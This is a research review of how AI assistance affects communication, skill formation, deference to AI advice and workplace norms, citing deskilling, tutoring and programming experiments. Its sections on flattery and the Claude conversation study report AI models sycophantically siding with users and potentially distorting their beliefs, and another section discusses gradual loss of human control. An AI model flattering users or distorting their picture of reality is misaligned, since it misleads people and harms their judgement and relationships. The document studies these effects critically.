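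Other people know the language but dread writing. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* reviews earlier research which found that users of AI writing help felt less anxious and communicated better. Some people also use AI to practise what to say in person. In *Exploring nursing students' experiences of using generative AI for emotional intelligence learning*, one student expected AI to change how they spoke, because their earlier way of comforting people "just wasn't working". The students treated the AI's advice as a reference and adapted it to the patient. Interviews like these show what people value in the help, but not whether patients felt better comforted.

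These writers also have the most to lose from suspicion. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners may come to associate words such as "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. A non-native speaker who learned formal English partly from a chatbot could then face a new prejudice for using such words.

### Whether to mention it

People have not yet settled on when to say that AI helped with a message. Some workers hide it from their employers, and the chat experiment suggests one reason, since partners liked the effects of suggested replies but disliked people they suspected of using them. Someone who admits to using AI may therefore be liked less than someone who hides it. Honesty helps readers, though. When recruiters in *Labor market signals* learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

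How much a reader needs to know whether AI wrote a message depends on what the message is for. Someone who gets "Thursday works for me" loses nothing if software wrote it, as long as the sender is free on Thursday. A widow who gets a letter of condolence may care a great deal, and so may an employer who reads a cover letter as a sign of the applicant's interest.

A label such as "written with AI" would cover both a letter that someone drafted in Polish and had translated, and one that nobody read before sending. On Freelancer.com, most people who used the AI tool sent its letters with little or no editing. Those who spent longer revising them were more likely to get the job, though they may also have wanted it more. Senders would tell the reader more by saying what they did themselves, such as checking the figures or writing the first draft.

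## How handing over tasks affects skill and judgement

Someone who lets an assistant do a task may lose the ability to do it, never develop that ability, or keep it but prefer not to use it. People often call all three deskilling, but strictly the term covers only the first two, when a person loses or never develops an ability because a tool does the task instead.

Suppose three drivers follow a navigation app to work. Anna knew the city well ten years ago but has forgotten it. Ben moved there last year and has always used the app. Carla could draw the route from memory but uses the app for traffic warnings. All three arrive on time, so their journeys look the same. If their phones failed, only Anna and Ben would get lost. To tell Anna from Ben, a researcher would also need to know how well each knew the city before using the app.

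To show that people like Anna have lost a skill, a study has to test them without the tool before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. To show that people like Ben fail to learn, a study can randomly assign learners to practise with or without the tool, then test them all without it. To show that people like Carla hand over a task but keep the skill, a study needs records of them handing it over and a test in which they do as well as ever on their own.

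Ordinary usage data can't replace these tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the records AI companies collect cover huge numbers of people but mostly show how those people use abilities they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper claims that nobody has the data to know whether AI is eroding learning across society.

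### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

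A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything that changed that winter.

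The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men. The men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. A few doctors with unusually good results in the autumn could account for much of the fall, since such results tend not to last. When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no more than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either AI did not make up for what the doctors had lost, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

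Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it, and they might recover quickly once they noticed the lapse.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were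 no better after using AI than before, so they don't seem to have learned from it.

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the odds before they started, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian result is evidence against a fall as large as the Polish one, but it can't rule out a smaller fall, and the studies counted different types of growth. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it. Switching might itself make people careless on the days without help.

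The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year Japanese study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered only one hospital, and some of the researchers had helped develop the software. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. It suggests that the software may draw attention to tiny, harmless growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a problem with using AI rather than a lasting loss of skill. However, patients were not randomly assigned to AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed.

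Together, these studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors quickly lose their skills. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. None of the studies followed doctors who had relied on AI for ten years, the way Anna relied on her app.

### Practising with an assistant

The evidence that assistants can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can choose at random which learners get one. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a GPT-4 tutor that teachers had helped prepare and that gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The rest had only their usual materials.

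The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had practised with the chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. If the students who had never had AI averaged 60 out of 100, the chatbot group would average about 50. Students who had practised with the tutor avoided most of this harm.

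Both tools could solve the problems, so the harm probably came from how students used them. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot copied what it gave them, even when the answers were wrong, and misjudged how much they had learned. A student who finishes a page of homework in ten minutes may well think she understands it, and her teacher sees a page of correct answers.

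AI can also help people learn maths. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found that scores rose by 17% among those who got help written by ChatGPT and by about 2% among those who got none. Help written by human tutors was no better. The help consisted of prepared hints and worked solutions, and people couldn't ask for the answer to the next question.

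Adults learning on the job face the same choice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, roughly 50% compared with 65% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. The group without AI took about 25 minutes on average and the AI group about 23, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 programmers without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI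 did.

Some people with AI saved little time because they spent so long writing questions to it, in one case up to 11 minutes in total. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
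| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who used AI to understand the library, Trio, scored about as well as those without it, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone curious about how code works may ask more questions and would have scored well anyway. Participants also had little reason to learn, because the experiment lasted about an hour and they were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. An engineer who expects to use Trio for the next two years might take more time to learn it.

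Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which can do a job without the user having to work out what to ask. They haven't tested this. Both did the research through Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, so their employer had no obvious interest in finding such a loss.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. People asked AI for help more often when it was cheaper to use, and those who asked most did worse afterwards. People who find puzzles hard may ask for more help, so AI may not fully explain their lower scores.

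*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern in practice records that may reflect AI use was associated with slower progress among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among some of the newer contestants in one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern did better without AI. The paper's explanation is that two programmers can produce the same work with AI when only one of them is still practising, and that contests without AI filter out the one who isn't. But people who reach elite contests differ from everyone else in talent and motivation, and the data can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of how they used AI.

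### Still able, but less willing

A person can keep a skill but become reluctant to use it. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, with about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management. Each did a writing task like those in their job. Some wrote it themselves, some worked on their own ideas with AI, and some had to copy and paste an AI's answer. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI.

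After the first task, people who had copied and pasted felt almost 20% less ownership of the text than those who had written it themselves. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work without AI, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who had collaborated with AI felt much the same as those who had written alone.

Copying at first raised people's enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%. But once they had to write for themselves, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than those who had written by hand all along. Their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed lower through the second task.

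This experiment measured only feelings, and only for a few minutes after the copying. It can't show a loss of skill, because half an hour is too short for people to forget how to write an email. But it suggests how someone might stop using a skill she still has. Writing becomes less satisfying once she has seen how little effort it could take, and she may doubt that she does it well. If she then lets the assistant write everything for years, she may actually get worse at it.

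The experiment also forced people to copy, which most employees can choose not to do. Students interviewed for *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* felt that work was still theirs, even if they hadn't written every sentence, as long as they had set its goals, judged what the AI produced, revised it in their own voice and could explain the result.

### Following advice

Using an assistant well also takes judgement, because its advice is sometimes wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 patients in 100 correctly, and an AI gets 90 right. If she always follows the AI, she will get 90 right, so deferring to it is better than ignoring it. If she can also correct five of its ten mistakes without rejecting any correct advice, she will get 95. The value of her own skill therefore depends on how well she can recognise the AI's mistakes.

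Experiments suggest that people find this difficult. In one that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading breast scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another, wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI critically. Sánchez considers both results preliminary because the studies were small or had weak designs. The studies also looked only at single decisions, so they can't show whether years of following advice would make a doctor worse at noticing mistakes.

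People can also rely on AI too little. In a randomised trial of harder diagnostic problems, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have done better if they had deferred to the model more.

People and AI can work very well together when the task is narrow. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors who handed part of the scan reading to AI gave patients better care. They found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

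### Flattery in personal conflicts

A doctor eventually learns whether a patient had cancer, but someone who asks an assistant whether she was unfair to her sister may never get a clear answer. She is also likely to tell the story from her own side. If the assistant mostly agrees with her, she loses one of the main benefits of an outside opinion.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

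Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 people read a made-up conflict and either a flattering or a more critical AI response. In another, 800 people chatted about a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that was randomly assigned to be flattering or not. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large among people who read about the made-up conflict.

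The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things, which may explain part of the effect. People still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Like the people who wrote with slanted assistants, they seem to have judged the software's influence on them poorly.

Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, so their experiments can't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than a loyal friend, who may also take the user's side. They also didn't check whether anyone apologised. Some people in the live chats may have been in the right, in which case a critical AI would have misled them. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are good evidence that a single conversation can change how people judge their own conduct. Users prefer the flattering AI even though it makes them less willing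 to reconcile, so companies have an incentive to offer it.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values.

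A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, or in which the user let it make moral judgements or handed over a decision or action that involved the user's values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

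For example, asking Claude whether to send a message counts as mild, because the user keeps control of a small decision. Repeatedly asking what to do about important matters is moderate, and leaving decisions to Claude across much of one's life is severe. The potential to distort reality is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.

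Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate varied widely by subject. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health or society, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

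A smaller number of conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% a user appeared to have acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it immediately or that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people who regret a message may not return to say so, and some never realise that they were misled.

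The ratings could also be too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but on a four-level scale that still allows a moderate case to count as severe. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low error rate matters. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in 1.5 million conversations, compared with the roughly 1,140 that the study found with severe potential to distort reality. The researchers noticed one mistake of this kind when their search for users who treated Claude as a master also turned up users who had told Claude to call them master.

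On either reading, most conversations were harmless in this respect. But at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still be 76,000 conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't say why, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found about flattery.

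### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small acts of delegation could eventually leave humanity without control over its future, if companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI because it does each job better or more cheaply. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeover or on AI that plots against people.

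People can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and they get most of the money to buy it from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and what the economy produced would depend less on what they wanted. They might still live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, but they would lose the power they have when others need their work.

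The whole argument has six premises, and the studies of individual users bear on only a few of them:

| Premise | What the studies of users add |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically | Nothing |
| People keep them that way on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems depend on human work and thought | Nothing direct |
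| If the systems need people less, people have less influence over them | People do hand over work and decisions, but no study measured their influence on society |
| Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Users reward flattery with higher ratings, even when it may harm their relationships |
| The systems affect one another, so companies that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to change laws and attitudes | Nothing |
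| If the systems drift away from what people want together, people could lose control of resources and perhaps the means to survive | Nothing |

The premise about harmful rewards has the most support. A company that trains a model on users' ratings may unintentionally make it more flattering. This is still far from an economy that no longer serves people, and a company that notices the problem can change what it rewards.

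Loss of skill matters less to the argument than loss of power, and either can happen without the other. Workers could keep every skill they have and still lose their bargaining power if employers no longer needed them. Nineteenth-century mill workers could strike for overtime pay because the mill could not run without them. A society whose members have forgotten how to do arithmetic by hand, meanwhile, can still vote out its government.

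Skills can decline through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. Fewer people can then do the job, which makes using AI more attractive. The learning experiments show a related problem, since someone can complete years of tasks with an assistant and still be unable to do them alone. But the experiments don't show that anyone has stopped investing in training.

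The labour market so far shows little sign that employers need people much less. Humlum and Vestergaard found no large effects on pay or hours in Denmark, but AI has become much more capable since then, so their result is weak evidence about the years ahead. Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about what happens when AI can do nearly all human work, and no study of present users can settle that.

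### People have always delegated

One reply to these worries is that people have always handed tasks over and have mostly gained by it. Most people in cities cannot bake bread, mend shoes or pull a tooth, but they live better than people who had to do everything for themselves. Not having to do sums on paper also gives people more time to think about what the sums are for.

Sharma and colleagues accept part of this reply. They give the example of a sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. He has lost a skill, but he still knows where the ship is and can take it where he wants, so he is not disempowered in their sense. They treat deference the same way. A patient who follows her doctor's advice is usually acting in her own interest, even though she couldn't have worked out the treatment herself.

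Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both, so there may be no higher-level task for people to move on to. That is a good reason not to rely on history alone, though it applies more to an AI that runs a whole department than to one that drafts emails.

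Whether giving up a skill is a gain depends partly on how reliable the tool is and how bad a day without it would be. It also depends on whether the person still needs the skill to check the tool's work. A programmer who supervises AI code has to find its errors, and this ability suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A traveller who translates a menu with her phone doesn't need to be able to find errors in the translation, because at worst she will order a meal she doesn't like.

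Learners can lose more than experts by handing over a task, because one skill often prepares them for another. A student who lets an assistant rearrange her equations and never learns to do it herself will struggle with physics the following year. An accountant who learned how thirty years ago and has since forgotten may never need the skill.

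## Why gradual change goes unnoticed, and how to measure it

A support worker whose target jumps overnight from 20 customer questions a day to 30 will notice, and probably complain. If the same rise takes two years, she may only feel that work is a little busy at the moment. She judges her workload against a baseline of what seems normal, and that baseline moves too. This hides slow change from the people living through it and from researchers who rely on their memories.

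### The moving baseline

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of researchers in his field measured losses against the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers. The next generation started with fewer fish and treated that as normal, so the total loss was easy to miss. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

One person's baseline can also move. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) found this with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. But where unusual cold had returned for more than five years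 in a row, it no longer prompted extra posts. People seemed to be comparing the weather with what it had been two to eight years earlier.

People might have stopped posting about the cold because it no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had apparently stopped remarking on the cold without getting used to it. The results for heat were similar but less precise, and came only from humid places. If office workers react similarly, many may still dislike the pace of work after everyone has stopped complaining about it.

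Suppose a firm expects an accounts clerk to process 100 invoices a week, and the expectation rises by 2% a month. She compares each month with the average of the previous twelve. After two years:

- Expected output: 100 × 1.02²⁴ = 160.8, or 61% above the start
- Average of the previous twelve months: 141.7
- Output compared with that average: 160.8 ÷ 141.7 = 1.13, or about 13% above normal

From the end of the first year, the gap is 13% every month, so the second year feels no worse than the end of the first. If the rise stops after two years, the gap closes within another year and 161 invoices feel normal. A colleague who joined after 18 months started at 143, so by the end of the second year they have also seen a rise of only 13%. Staff turnover can therefore shift what feels normal within two years, a change that took a generation in Pauly's fisheries.

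The result depends on the assumed twelve-month window. A clerk who clearly remembers her first month, or who keeps her old timesheets, will see the whole 61% increase. People seem to judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years ago. If they judged work the same way, a rise of 2% a month would be obvious to anyone who had been there long enough.

### When slow replies become rare

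People's idea of what counts as a problem can also change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, some students were shown fewer blue ones, and they began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue. In further experiments, this happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

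The same thing happened with more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the doubtful ones. By analogy, once nobody in an office waits until the next day to answer, a reply after four hours may start to count as slow. People could then complain about slow replies as often as before, even though everyone answers much faster.

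This effect does not always appear. When people search for something rare, such as a particular object in a cluttered picture, they usually miss more of it than when it is common. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that which of the two effects appears depends critically on feedback on people's answers. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite research in which people's idea of a large body shifted when they judged women's bodies but not men's, and a later experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare cases covered a wider range. None of these experiments involved email, so the four-hour reply is only a plausible example.

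*AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026), an opinion article, warns of similar "value drift" in organisations that use AI. For example, a small business might come to understand responsiveness as an instant AI-generated reply instead of a careful answer from a person. The article offers no data, but its example points to a problem for surveys. If employees took "prompt" to mean the same day in 2024 and within the hour in 2026, they could agree both times that they reply promptly, and the survey would show no change.

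### What each method can detect

The strongest evidence that an assistant causes a change comes from giving it to people chosen at random and comparing them with a group that goes without it. Other influences, such as a busy season or a new manager, then affect both groups alike. But people willing to go without an assistant are getting harder to find.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when studying software developers. In early 2025, it found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a new experiment with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect.

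METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden, and another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. This reluctance to work without AI makes the time savings hard to measure, but it is also a finding about habits.

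A researcher can also take the tool away and test people again. This shows which effects persist without it, such as a lost skill or a deadline that colleagues still expect each other to meet. The test needs a similar group that keeps the tool, since other conditions may change in the meantime, as they did in the Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy. It also needs to last more than a few days, because someone who loses her assistant for three days can put off difficult emails until it comes back, and she may be slow at first only because she is out of practice.

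Repeated surveys can record beliefs, as long as the wording stays the same and people answer in hours or other numbers rather than words such as "fast". Many surveys of AI at work instead ask people once whether expectations have risen, so the answers depend on memory. For example, 29% of the public servants who used generative AI said it had increased what people expected of them. The true share could be higher if their sense of what was normal had shifted. It could also be lower, because people who feel overworked today may remember the past as easier than it was. Asking the same people what others expect of them now, and again in a year, avoids relying on memory. Even then, a survey without a comparison group can't show what caused the change.

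Unlike payroll records, time diaries can show where saved time goes. But an employee who records her day in half-hour blocks will probably write "lunch" for a break in which she also sent three prompts to an AI agent. Diaries are also tiring to keep, so the busiest people may give up first.

Collections of text and speech can include material from before anyone thought of studying the change, so researchers could trace "delve" in podcasts recorded before ChatGPT. Such collections contain what people wrote or said, but seldom where they got a phrase or whether they liked using it.

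Usage logs give the most exact timing. They can show that someone accepted a draft at 9:42 p.m. and sent it four seconds later, but not whether she was afraid of looking idle. They also don't record what happens outside the tool, so the study of Claude conversations could mostly measure only the potential for harm. A fall in use is also hard to interpret, because the person may have gone back to writing her own emails or switched to a private account.

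### Why the untreated are not untouched

Even a well-run randomized experiment can miss a change in a norm if people with the tool work alongside people without it. Suppose everyone in a ten-person team takes six hours to answer an email. Five of them get an assistant that drafts replies, and their average falls to two hours. The other five now look slow by comparison, so they hurry, and their average falls to three. Comparing the two halves of the team shows an effect of one hour. But a similar team where nobody has the assistant still takes six hours, so the real change is four hours for people with the tool and three for people without it. If the second group hurried enough to match the first, the comparison within the team would show no effect.

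Most of the people Dillon and colleagues studied had few coworkers with Copilot, so they were probably under little of this pressure. Studies without random assignment can have the same problem with their comparison groups. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers who write with AI with others who don't. It acknowledges that some of the others may pick up new practices from coauthors who do, which would make the study understate the effect. As a check, it repeats the comparison without researchers who already had such coauthors before ChatGPT's release.

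A better solution is to randomise twice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, did this in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. They divided the doctors at random into two groups. In one, a random half of each doctor's patients could consult an AI chatbot before the visit, and in the other, none could. Comparing patients without access in the first group with patients in the second could therefore show whether doctors had changed how they treated everyone.

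The chatbot often warned patients about medicines and readily recommended tests. Patients with access to it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. But patients without access got the same treatment from both groups of doctors, and the differences between the doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. The doctors had responded to individual patients without changing their general practice.

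This is some of the best evidence against the idea that when some people use AI, professionals automatically start treating everybody else differently. But the doctors had only light exposure, since 17% of patients with access used the chatbot and about one in twelve of these doctors' patients had consulted it before arriving. A month is also a short time for a doctor to change a routine. The patients may have changed more, since those offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests in the following months.

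### A study of reply times in one firm

A firm about to introduce an email assistant could test whether the assistant changes how fast people expect answers. Suppose the firm has 60 teams of 20 people who mostly email others in their own team. It randomly assigns the teams to three groups of 20. In one group nobody gets the assistant, in another a random half of each team gets it, and in the third everyone does. Researchers measure all 60 teams for three months before the rollout and twelve months after. Then half of the full-access teams lose the assistant for two months.

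The researchers can get reply times for ordinary messages within each team from the mail server. Managers should see only totals for each group, because employees who think their boss is watching will reply faster whichever software they have. The researchers also need to record any instruction about reply speed, because faster replies that a manager ordered are a real change but not drift.

Every three months, employees answer questions about the same invented message, for example a colleague's email at ten on a Tuesday morning about something that isn't urgent. The questions follow the scheme that Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, developed for child marriage, which separates what people believe themselves from what they believe about others:

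1. When would you answer?
2. When would most people in your team answer?
3. By when ought someone to answer?
4. What will most of your team say to question 3?

Questions 2 and 4 have correct answers, so the researchers can offer a small prize for accurate guesses. A gap between the answers to questions 3 and 4 would show that a team keeps up its pace because its members misjudge one another. The researchers can test whether people's choices depend on their colleagues by telling a random half of the participants that everyone in the invented team replies the next day, then checking whether that half allows itself more time.

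Half of the employees surveyed should answer as the person who sent the message. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight experiments with 4,004 people, which found that recipients of non-urgent work emails outside working hours overestimate how quickly the sender expects a reply. Researchers who survey only recipients could therefore mistake this overestimate for what senders actually expect.

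| Result after a year | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only people with the assistant reply faster, and expectations stay the same | A convenience, with no new norm |
| Colleagues without it in the half-access teams also speed up, and everyone believes that most people now reply sooner | A descriptive norm |
| People also believe that their colleagues disapprove of slower replies | A social norm |
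| Teams that lose the assistant still expect the faster replies | A norm that no longer depends on the tool |
| All three groups change equally | Something else in the firm |

The researchers should decide in advance which result would count against drift. They might agree, for example, that a two-hour fall in the answers to question 4 would matter. If the full-access teams' answers at the end of the year are close to those of the teams without the assistant, and the uncertainty is small enough to rule out a two-hour difference, the researchers have found no drift of that size.

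Whether the study can rule this out depends more on the number of teams than on the number of people, because colleagues tend to give similar answers. The usual formula is:

effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (team size − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between teams. If ρ is 0.2, the 400 people in each group provide only as much information as 400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 83, independent people. If individual answers typically differ from the average by four hours (their standard deviation), the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about an hour and a quarter. A result near zero would therefore rule out a two-hour fall but not a one-hour fall. With ten teams in each group instead of twenty, the margin would be nearly two hours, and we could conclude very little from a result near zero.

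The study would still miss some things. Clients outside the firm may influence how quickly employees reply, and teams with the assistant may lead other teams to reply faster on shared projects. A norm could also take longer than a year to form. If many employees already answer within the hour before the study begins, expectations have little room to change.

### Who can judge the change?

Suppose expected reply times in the full-access teams fall from six hours to two, and most employees say they like it. Their approval may be a result of the change. The technology researcher Saffron Huang raises this problem about clocks in *Control and Consciousness of Time*. She treats timekeeping as a social protocol, a codified procedure that coordinates what people do. People resist a new protocol partly because they dislike change, but once it is part of their lives, it shapes what they notice and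 value. Since neither their early resistance nor their later approval is neutral, she concludes that there is "no ground-truth sentiment" by which to judge the protocol.

Her first example is a sundial that a Roman commander brought home from Sicily in 263 BC. A character in a play by Plautus curses whoever discovered the hours and says that when he was a boy, his stomach was the best sundial. Other Romans happily used sundials for astrology. In Cape Town, colonists fired a cannon at noon every day to assert their control, yet people came to rely on it because watches were scarce and inaccurate.

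Huang is right that neither the early complaints nor the later approval is neutral, but both can be informative. People who remember life before a change know something their grandchildren don't, while the grandchildren know what it is like to live with the change. If both object to the same thing, neither dislike of novelty nor habit can explain why they agree. Some harms also last after people stop talking about them, as the Twitter posts about cold weather suggest. Huang recommends following how people's feelings change over time instead of looking for one correct verdict.

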